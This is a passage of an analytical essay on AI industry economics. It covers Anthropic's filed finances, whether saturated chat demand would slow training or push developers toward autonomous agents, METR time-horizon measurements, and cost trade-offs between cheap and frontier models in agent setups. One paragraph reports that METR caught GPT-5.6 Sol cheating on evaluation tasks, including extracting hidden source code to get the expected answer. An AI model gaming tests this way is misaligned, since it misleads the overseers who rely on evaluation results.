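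Anthropic also has legal aims besides profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. That purpose could justify training a model that loses money, or holding back one that would make money. Mowshowitz infers that Anthropic won't slow frontier development on its own and wants any measures to slow it to apply across the industry. If so, Anthropic's wider aims probably won't make it cut training much sooner than its rivals.

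### What developers can afford

Acting on any of these motives takes money. Anthropic's amended filing from November 2026 is the clearest current evidence of how much a leading developer has. The figures below come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
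| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Neither the slower growth nor the operating loss is good evidence of a plateau. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would increase nearly fivefold in a year. Anthropic blames the loss mainly on computing capacity that it bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. Its expenses also include $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations, and without those charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which had risen in value.

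The filing contains some evidence of pressure on prices. Cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Growth in use added about $6 billion, ten times as much, so revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

Anthropic's spending commitments are much more worrying if demand levels off. The company has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

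Suppose Anthropic's revenue stopped growing at its third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, and the $895.4 billion fell due evenly over ten years, or about $90 billion a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's current spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year. If that spending rose to $90 billion and other costs stayed the same, Anthropic would lose about $50 billion a year. The $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September would cover those losses for about three years.

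During those three years, weak demand might even speed up training. A developer that has committed to pay for chips must pay whether or not customers use them, so it may as well train models on the idle ones. Leicht points out that customers and researchers compete for the same limited computing capacity, so rapid adoption can slow development. By the same reasoning, a sudden drop in demand should give researchers more chips until the developer can cancel contracts or rent the capacity to someone else.

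Caution about spending has been hard to maintain. In December 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei complained that some companies "pull the risk dial too far". Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, takes this remark to be aimed at Altman. In February Amodei still described Anthropic as the more restrained spender, but by autumn it had made the commitments described above. Kim thinks Anthropic had underestimated demand for computing. Its revenue soared in the meantime, so demand explains the change at least as well as rivalry does.

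Lenders have financed expansion well before the sales arrived. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and data centers that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the expansion when its revenue was below $9 billion a year, and lenders arranged much of the money before revenue jumped. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to limit the growth of frontier computing in the near term.

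The terms of those loans make the conclusion less reassuring. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for the chips, and the chipmaker Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stopped paying. The investors charged 5.75% on most of the backed debt and 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which had no backing and would be repaid last. Google gave similar support for the data centers. Both companies profit from the hardware, so their support depends on the same expectation of growth. The lenders were betting on a company whose revenue then grew fivefold in a few months. We don't know what they would do after two years of flat revenue.

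The companies that back such loans have limits too. According to Epoch AI's figures in June, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's total computing capacity. They can't do this indefinitely, and total spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding it up further would require dramatic changes in the economy. The Information describes capital as already becoming the main bottleneck, though it did so when introducing a panel of executives whose companies borrow to build data centers.

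So a plateau probably wouldn't slow training at once, although it would in Hao and Merrill's model, where the developer simply picks the most profitable budget. Existing cash and contracts could keep training going for perhaps two or three years. OpenAI would probably be affected sooner than Anthropic, unless its finances have improved greatly, because it spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025, while Anthropic spent $1.03 last quarter. Training would slow when investors and lenders stopped believing that growth would resume.

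### Slower spending and slower capability

Even if spending on training stopped growing, models would keep improving, because each dollar would buy more. In Hao and Merrill's model with γ = 1, the developer responds to a tenfold hardware gain by spending a quarter less, but the quality of its AI still rises by about 35%. With γ = −0.77, quality rises by about 57%. A ceiling on willingness to pay therefore slows improvement much less than you would expect from the change in spending.

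A rough calculation for the whole industry gives a similar result. According to Epoch's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance each year. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, a flat budget would buy the equivalent of about 4.5 times as much computation each year. The current multiple is about 15, because computation itself is growing fivefold a year. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of computation, so a flat budget would preserve about 55% of the current pace. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the frontier would gain about 8 points a year instead of the recent 14 or so.

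New methods can also change the pace of progress. Epoch finds that models without step-by-step reasoning improved by only 6 points a year on the same index, less than half the rate since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The speedup did not require anyone to double their budget, although reasoning models use more computation to answer each question.

But efficiency may not keep improving threefold a year on a flat budget, because researchers need computing power to find better methods and to check that they work in large models. If efficiency gains fell to 1.7-fold a year, the frontier would advance at about 35% of its current pace, or 5 points a year.

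Efficiency gains also don't automatically improve the strongest models. The usual estimates measure how much less computation it takes to match an existing level of performance, and Leicht observes that such gains have so far appeared below the frontier, in small models that are cheaper but weaker than the best ones. Raffel would like developers to shrink models that are already good enough instead of building larger ones. A developer whose buyers had little use for stronger models would have a commercial reason to do this, since a model that was cheaper to run would raise its profit on every token it sold and a stronger one might not.

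## Whether a plateau would turn developers toward autonomous work

When buyers have no use for better chat answers, a developer can produce the same answers more cheaply or look for work that people will pay more to have a model do. The redirection view predicts that it will turn to long tasks done by agents, and economists have a theory of when such a shift should happen.

### Innovation that follows profit

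The theory is called directed technical change. John Hicks proposed an early version in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), arguing that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu developed the idea in *Directed Technical Change* (2002), which models the reward for improving a technology as depending on the price of what it produces and on how many people would use it.

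Suppose a chatbot has 50 million subscribers who would each pay $1 a month more for next year's improvement, or $600 million a year in total. Another 2 million people use the same company's agent and would each pay $20 a month more for a better one, or $480 million a year. If the company can make only one of the improvements, it will choose chat. Now suppose that demand for better chat saturates, and subscribers would pay only 10 cents a month more for it. Improving chat is then worth only $60 million a year, and the company turns to agents, even though demand for them hasn't risen.

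The economist W. E. G. Salter's objection to Hicks also applies here. In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), Salter pointed out that firms welcome any cut in total cost, so they have no special reason to economise on whatever has just become expensive. If an AI company can afford to spend $200 million on improving chat and another $200 million on improving agents, it will do both before chat saturates. Afterwards it will drop the chat improvement, but it has no reason to spend more on agents than before. Agents' share of the research budget rises from half to all, while the work on agents stays the same.

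Saturation speeds up work on autonomy only if chat and agents compete for something scarce, such as researchers or chips. They probably do, since developers were short of computing capacity for much of 2025 and early 2026. But saturation can free only the resources that developers were using to improve chat.

Innovation also depends on what is technically easy. David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) found that American inventors patented more energy-saving technology when energy prices rose, but that the existing knowledge they could build on also had a strong effect. If agents became easier to improve just as demand for chat was saturating, developers would have turned to agents for both reasons, and the shift alone wouldn't show how much was due to demand.

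### How small errors add up

The redirection view needs a reason why buyers would value an improvement more in an agent than in a chatbot. If a task takes n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 1 step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
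| 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

If a chatbot's accuracy rose from 99% to 99.9%, someone who asks it six questions a day would get a bad answer about every five and a half months instead of every 17 days. Many people wouldn't notice the difference. The same improvement in an agent's accuracy on each step would take it from failing most 100-step tasks to completing about 90% of them.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this model to explain why time horizons have grown so quickly. If ε is the error rate per step, the longest task that succeeds with probability q has about this many steps:

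n ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

If a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, and any error fails the task, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same is true of a task of about 693 steps. Error rates tend to fall as a power of the computation used in training, and that computation has grown exponentially. The length of tasks that models can complete would therefore grow exponentially even if no developer had set out to build a more autonomous model, so this growth is weak evidence that developers have turned toward autonomous work.

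The model's most important omission is recovery from errors. An agent that runs its code and sees it fail can fix it and still complete the task. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten, it does about as well on a 100-step task as an agent that makes errors on 0.1% of steps and repairs none. Some errors can't be repaired, though. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. Those two actions, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, would have made the run a failure even if the other 96 had been flawless.

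Real errors aren't independent either. If they were, an agent would have about the same chance of succeeding at every task of a given length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of a task's difficulty evidently comes from something other than its length.

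### What a delegated task is worth

Reliability matters to buyers because it determines whether handing over a task saves money. A simple formula for the value of delegating one task is:

V = pL − C − R

Here p is the chance of success, L is the cost of the labour saved, C is the cost of checking the result and R is the cost of running the agent. Suppose a task would take an employee ten hours at $80 an hour, checking the agent's work takes three hours, and the run costs $60. Delegating the task then loses about $7 on average at a 37% success rate and gains $424 at 90%.

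The improvement is therefore worth $431 on this one task. A chatbot would have to give 160 answers, each saving $5 of labour, to save the same $800. The same improvement in accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, would add only about $7 to their total value.

Reliability can also matter much more than price. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Rijo (2026), *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. A cut of that size would save $24 in this example.

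The formula assumes that the person checking catches every failure. If that person misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs the company $5,000, delegation loses an average of $324 a task at a 37% success rate and gains $376 at 90%. If a thorough automatic test replaced the three hours of checking, delegating even to the agent that succeeds 37% of the time would gain about $233 a task.

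### What buyers and sellers have done

The available revenue figures fit the prediction that long tasks bring in more money. Rijo reports that people who use Anthropic's enterprise product for anything other than coding average less than $75 a month. At that rate, it would take about 75 million of them to produce the $68 billion a year that Anthropic was earning in the third quarter, so most of its revenue must come from heavier use. The growth of programming on OpenRouter during 2025 also fits the prediction. However, while high revenue from coding agents shows that they are worth building, it doesn't show that developers would have neglected them if chat had stayed lucrative.

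OpenAI's preferred way of charging is more closely connected to saturation. Sarah Friar, its finance chief, told a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026 that she would like to stop counting tokens and charge enterprise customers only for completed work, as Roytburg reports. In the same talk, Friar said that the price cut had made GPT-5.6 Luna cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models. As its tokens become a commodity, OpenAI has an obvious reason to sell something else.

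Charging for results would also change what OpenAI gains from a more reliable agent. If it charged $400 for the ten-hour task, each attempt would bring in an average of $146 at 37% success and $362 at 90%. When it charges by the token, a more reliable agent may bring in less per task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, and the customer pays for all eighty. But Friar was expressing a wish, and buyer and seller would first have to agree on what counts as complete, which is much harder for a marketing plan than for an invoice.

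Developers also plan to build more autonomous systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has built an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. OpenAI set the intern goal in autumn 2025, shortly after Altman said that chat was saturated. The timing is consistent with the redirection view, but the company wants the researcher largely for its own use, so the goal is weak evidence of what customers want.

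Spending on training environments would be better evidence, because it is hard to explain as marketing. An environment is a simulated workplace with a task for the agent and a way to score the result. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that Mechanize, a company that builds environments, describes each one as a week's work by one engineer to fix a single failure seen in a frontier model. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would be a serious commitment to agents, but we would need to know how the budget changed from year to year and what it replaced to tell whether weak demand for chat caused it.

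### How METR measures time horizons

If developers did turn toward autonomy, models should have become better at long tasks faster than at other things. METR's time horizons can help to test this. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as its length. The agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

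P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the test and revised its estimates. The time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. The enlarged test has 228 tasks, 66 of which take a person less than a minute, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Most of the others involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

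METR called the enlarged test "nearly saturated" in its February *Progress Report* (2026). Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of coding agents and the software market, therefore excludes models above 16 hours from its trend.

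Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest figures and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR estimated how long people would need for some of the new tasks, so the one-week horizon is less certain than the shorter ones were.

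The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The test may still exaggerate part of the speed-up since 2023. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks taking two minutes. A model can therefore go from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in 2023, and GPT-5's was over two hours in 2025, so models passed through the easier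 range in the same years that the trend appeared to accelerate. This can't explain why horizons have kept growing as fast since then.

Horizons on real work are much shorter. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeed on 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, less than a tenth of a working week. The agents did well at checking on training runs but failed on three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involving inference.

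*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a far larger gap at 80% success. Its figures imply that horizons at that rate are about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal work and nine on Google's, compared with nearly 27 hours for frontier models on METR's scale. The 27 hours is an estimate converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, not a METR measurement. Some of the work people give agents may also be impossible. If 15% of requests are, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which makes its horizon look very short. Even so, an employer deciding what can safely be delegated should probably give the companies' own data more weight than METR's test.

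### Autonomy and general capability

If developers had moved effort from general capability to autonomy, the time horizon should have grown faster while progress in general capability slowed or sped up less. The data don't show this. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the time horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, so it was growing about 1.6 times as fast in 2025 as it had historically. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability, more than doubled in speed once reasoning models arrived.

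General capability then sped up again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. By comparison, shortening the doubling time from 131 days to 110 is a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. The periods don't match exactly, and the index probably measures some of the same coding skill that METR tests. But the comparison gives no sign that autonomy has gained at the expense of everything else.

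Other tests suggest that underlying ability has risen too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured how well the model answers without writing out any reasoning. Astra's 50% horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The median prediction in an earlier paper, *Think Fast*, was that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. An agent's tools and its practice at long jobs can't help much on a test like this, so Astra must have become more capable in general.

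### Other reasons to build agents

Developers could have put more work into agents for at least three reasons that have nothing to do with saturated chat.

One reason is that developers had found a training method that suits the work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. The method works best when a computer can check the result, as it can with code and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much better in METR's new tests on work that can be checked than on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*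 (2026) reports a similar result from Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own staff's work. None of them met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index.

Code makes it hard to tell this explanation from demand, because an automatic test both makes the training work and reduces how much checking the buyer has to do. Mathematics is a better test, because few people pay for proofs, yet reinforcement learning has made models much better at them. Companies spend heavily on management and legal strategy, but nobody can score the results automatically. If models keep improving faster at mathematics than at management, it will be because they are easier to train on mathematics, since management is worth more to customers.

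Developers also want automated AI researchers for their own use. Reed observes that the industry once pursued general intelligence but has converged on coding and AI research. *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, 龙's summary of OpenAI's figures, reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. At $600 a day, a researcher would use $150,000 worth over 250 working days, while someone using Anthropic's enterprise product for non-coding work averages less than $900 a year. OpenAI's agents were also running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked.

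Anthropic is in much the same position. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, Claude writes 90% of its own code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this speeds up the company's research. Mowshowitz summarises the result as a rough doubling in speed. Outsiders can't check that figure properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

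Developers' own demand for automated researchers could keep them working on autonomy even if customers lost interest in agents, at least while money for chips lasted. It also weakens the case that demand for chat had to saturate before they would turn to autonomy, because a company that believes an automated researcher would double its pace of research already has a strong reason to build one.

Developers wanted autonomous AI before they had a chatbot to sell. In 2016, OpenAI released Universe, software for training agents to use a computer's screen, keyboard and mouse. Its 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so OpenAI can't have adopted the goal because chat had stopped making money. Weak demand could still have affected how much money went toward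 that goal, and how soon.

The explanations make different predictions, which future data could test:

| Explanation | Where progress should be fastest | If buyers became willing to pay for better chat again |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated demand for chat | Long tasks that customers pay well for, some time after chat weakens | Developers would move some effort back to chat |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks a computer can check, whether or not anyone pays for them | Little change |
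| Developers' own research needs | Coding and AI research | Little change |
| A long-standing goal | Long tasks in general, from before ChatGPT | Little change |

The dates so far fit the alternatives better. Time horizons were already growing faster in 2024, before Altman's remark and most of the evidence that buyers were trading down to cheaper models. Budget changes also take months to affect a finished model, so any money developers moved in response to weak demand in late 2025 would mostly affect models released in 2026. However, developers may have expected saturation and started moving money earlier. Their internal forecasts of chat revenue from 2023 and 2024 would show whether they expected it.

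Comparing companies would also help. If saturated demand for chat drives the turn toward autonomous work, the turn should be sharpest at OpenAI, which has the largest chat business. Anthropic depended much less on consumer chat but moved into coding agents early, which suggests that the appeal of agents was enough to cause the turn without saturation. The best evidence would be quarterly records of how each developer divided researchers and computing capacity between chat and agents. If saturation redirected developers, the share going to agents should have risen after chat revenue fell short of expectations, and risen most where the shortfall was largest.

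### Can autonomy improve on its own?

The slowdown and redirection views assume that a developer can choose whether to improve general capability or autonomy, which is true to some extent. An agent's horizon depends on how many errors it makes and how many of them it repairs. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs half of them. A better general model that makes errors on 0.7% of steps would lengthen the horizon by about 43%, while training the old model to repair three-quarters of its errors would double it. Better tools can have a similar effect, because an agent that can run a test doesn't have to spot the mistake by reading the code. A developer can also let an agent work longer without asking permission, which makes it act more autonomously but doesn't make it better at finishing the task.

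These improvements will probably stop unless the underlying model gets better. An agent has to recognise a mistake before it can repair it, and a model that misunderstands a contract is likely to misunderstand it again when it checks its own summary. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites research in which time horizons rise with training computation according to a power law, although some of those horizons were estimated from benchmark scores.

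Reed doubts that general ability follows from more training on code. Reed thinks models become good at what they can practise, and that for most work outside programming, no record exists of people doing it. For example, a model can write convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion because people have posted plenty of it, but that doesn't make the model good at winning. Reed calls part of this argument a guess. If the argument is right, developers will have to get agents into many kinds of businesses to learn from what happens there, and autonomy outside programming will depend on customers willing to let them try.

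Developers can therefore trade general capability off against autonomy at the margin, mostly in programming and other work that a computer can check. A developer that stopped improving its general models would struggle to keep extending autonomy for long. With a flat training budget, general capability would advance at about 55% of its present pace, by the estimate given earlier for the whole industry. If growth in time horizons slowed in proportion, they would double every 200 days instead of every 110. To prevent this, a developer would have to make up the difference with better tools and training in long tasks.

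## Whether demand for autonomous work levels off too

A developer will pay for those tools and that training only if it expects buyers to keep paying for better agents. The redirection view assumes they will, but demand for agents could level off, as demand for better chat answers may have.

### Jobs that would have taken months

The case for lasting demand starts with a few very large jobs. In 2026 GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that this took about three and a half months and that one engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If that team had been six people costing $200,000 a year each, eighteen months of work would have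 cost $1.8 million, fifteen times the AI bill.

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, went through a similar rewrite in 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, 64 copies of a prerelease version of Claude Fable 5 wrote more than a million lines of code for about $165,000.

Savings this large suggest that GitHub would have paid several times as much for an agent that could do the job. But if a cheap agent could have produced the same code, GitHub would have paid almost nothing extra for a more capable one.

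Max Weinbach, an analyst at the research firm Creative Strategies, argues in Fast Company Middle East's *The era of ‘good enough’ AI has arrived* that cheap agents can't do such work. He says small models handle narrow tasks well but fail at more demanding ones, such as writing a whole program from a loose description, even with good agent software. Running a small model six times to get one right answer may cost almost nothing, but he thinks nearly every user would rather pay $20 a month to be almost sure of getting it the first time.

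Whether six cheap attempts can replace one good one depends on the cost of finding a correct answer among them. Suppose a small model has a 40% chance of finishing a coding job on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of six succeeds, and an automatic test can identify it for pennies. If an engineer paid $80 an hour has to spend an hour reading each attempt, checking all six could cost $480. Repetition also doesn't help with tasks the model fails every time, and METR's data on GPT-5 suggest such tasks are common.

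### Companies limit their spending

In spring 2026 many companies decided they were spending too much on agents. Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months because of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Semafor's *Companies evaluate aggressive AI spending as costs pile up* (2026). Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) reports that Microsoft cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, partly over cost. Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, heard from engineering leaders at mid-sized and large companies that were limiting each engineer's monthly spending on agents.

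Some of these companies had never deliberately chosen to buy so much. An employee with a flat-rate subscription pays nothing extra for another hour of an agent's work and may use it for tasks barely worth doing. In May, Anthropic switched the software company Workato to paying by the token. Workato's spending rose sevenfold on the first day, according to the Financial Times' *‘We created a monster’*, and it responded by making Anthropic's older, cheaper models the default. State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) relays a report that one Disney employee logged 460,000 interactions with Claude in nine days, on average more than one every two seconds, day and night. Growth in agent use before these limits therefore overstated what companies would pay for.

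The limits aren't good evidence of a plateau, though. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that AI had saved them much less than they had projected, but most still planned to spend more. The Next Web's *The AI race has quietly stopped being about who has the biggest* (2026) reports that Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said token prices needed to fall by as much as 90% for adoption to scale. He was complaining about the price, but he expects companies to use more. By September, Mills wrote in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (2026) that the sticker shock already felt like a distant memory, and Ramp's heaviest spenders were paying more per employee in October than in the summer.

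### Cheap workers with an expensive planner

A more serious challenge to the redirection view is that companies have learned to do long tasks mostly with cheap models. The Wall Street Journal reported on July 24, 2026 that companies were adding lower-priced models, some of them Chinese, alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic. OODA Loop's *Corporate America Has Suddenly Decided to Stop Blowing Money on AI* reproduces the article's opening, in which Mike Saeks of the coding company Cursor compares using the most powerful models for mundane tasks to driving a Lamborghini to the grocery store for milk. Cursor benefits if customers agree, because its software works with every major model and it sells a cheap one of its own.

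The Journal's main example was an experiment at Cursor in which agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. According to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Cursor's own account, the agents had no access to the internet, the original code or the tests Cursor would use to grade them. Planner agents split the job into pieces and made the design decisions, and worker agents wrote the code. 凤凰网's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's report, says the agents built a web browser, but that was an earlier project.

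| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 (Cursor's cheap model) | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Cursor only informally graded the runs that used Opus or Fable alone. The other four eventually passed the whole test suite, which contains millions of database queries. Most of the saving came from the workers, which cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the cheapest one. Lin concludes that few moments in a large task need frontier intelligence. Fable was nominally the stronger planner, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's, so the job cost 67% more for the same score. A customer in a hurry might still have preferred Fable, because its run passed about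 two-thirds of the tests within an hour.

Even in the cheapest run, about $928, or 69% of the money, went to the frontier model, compared with $5,153 when Opus did everything. For Anthropic to earn as much as before, customers would have to commission about five and a half times as many jobs. Since the price of a job fell by a factor of 3.8, that would require a price elasticity of about 1.3, which is possible but not something a developer could count on.

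The experiment favored cheap models in some ways. The agents had a complete manual, so they had little to guess, and SQLite's public source code was probably in the models' training data. Composer, though cheap, matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on benchmarks, according to The Decoder, so Cursor's workers were about as capable as the frontier models of a few months earlier.

Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, does something similar. According to 凤凰网, it gives routine work to GLM-5.2, a cheap Chinese model, which calls Claude Fable 5 for tasks it classifies as too hard. Fireworks AI, which hosts open-weight models and works with Harvey, tested an earlier version of this setup on 100 legal tasks. A task passed only if the work met all the criteria experts had written for it, about 60 per task.

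| Model | Tasks passed | Cost of all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 12 | $121 |
| GLM 5.1, with Claude Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | $954 |

The cheap model averaged less than one request for advice per task. The gap between 18 and 14 passes is small enough to be chance, but the mixed system evidently did about as well as Opus at 39% of the cost.

All of these systems failed more than 80% of the tasks. Opus met 91% of the criteria on average, but Fireworks AI points out that a report that catches eight of ten risks in a deal is "materially incomplete", not 80% useful. Harvey's largest tasks are harder still. They involve searching up to 80 million tokens of documents before one company buys another, and Harvey says no standard model or coding agent met more than 43.8% of the criteria on them. Law firms therefore still have plenty of reason to want better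 agents.

However, they may not buy them from a frontier developer. Harvey raised that score to 60.1% with GLM-5.2 by giving it better software for delegating work and then training it further. According to State of AI, researchers at the AI company Writer cut the cost per task by 41% by replacing only the software that coordinated six models, while keeping the models the same. Demand for autonomous work can thus keep growing while frontier developers earn less from each job, which weakens their reason to train more autonomous models.

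### What Amazon's cheaper agent is worth

Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on December 1, 2026, gives buyers another way to save money. On coding tasks that Amazon (2026) drew from its own businesses, Ergo passed 65.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that Ergo cost $1.41 per task, a tenth of what Opus cost.

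Opus therefore costs about $12.70 more per task and succeeds about 20 percentage points more often. It is the better buy if a success is worth at least $64 more than a failure, and an hour of that engineer's time costs more than $64. A company that can test results automatically could try Ergo first and send only its failures to Opus. This would be cheaper than using Opus alone, at about $6.30 per task, and should solve at least as many tasks.

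Amazon's results also support Weinbach's argument about demanding tasks:

| Share of tasks passed | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 74.2% | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| Amazon's coding tasks | 65.4% | 85.3% | 78.7% |
| Amazon's "Ultra Long Horizon" tasks | 20.5% | 60.1% | 72.6% |

Ergo is level with the best models on the public test but far behind on the longest tasks. Amazon had no commercial reason to exaggerate that gap. Fable costs twice as much per token as Opus but clearly beats it only on the longest tasks. So buyers with very long jobs still have good reason to pay for the strongest agents, but cheaper ones may soon be good enough. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship in April 2026, passed only 7.3% of the longest tasks, and within eight months a much cheaper model passed nearly three times that share.

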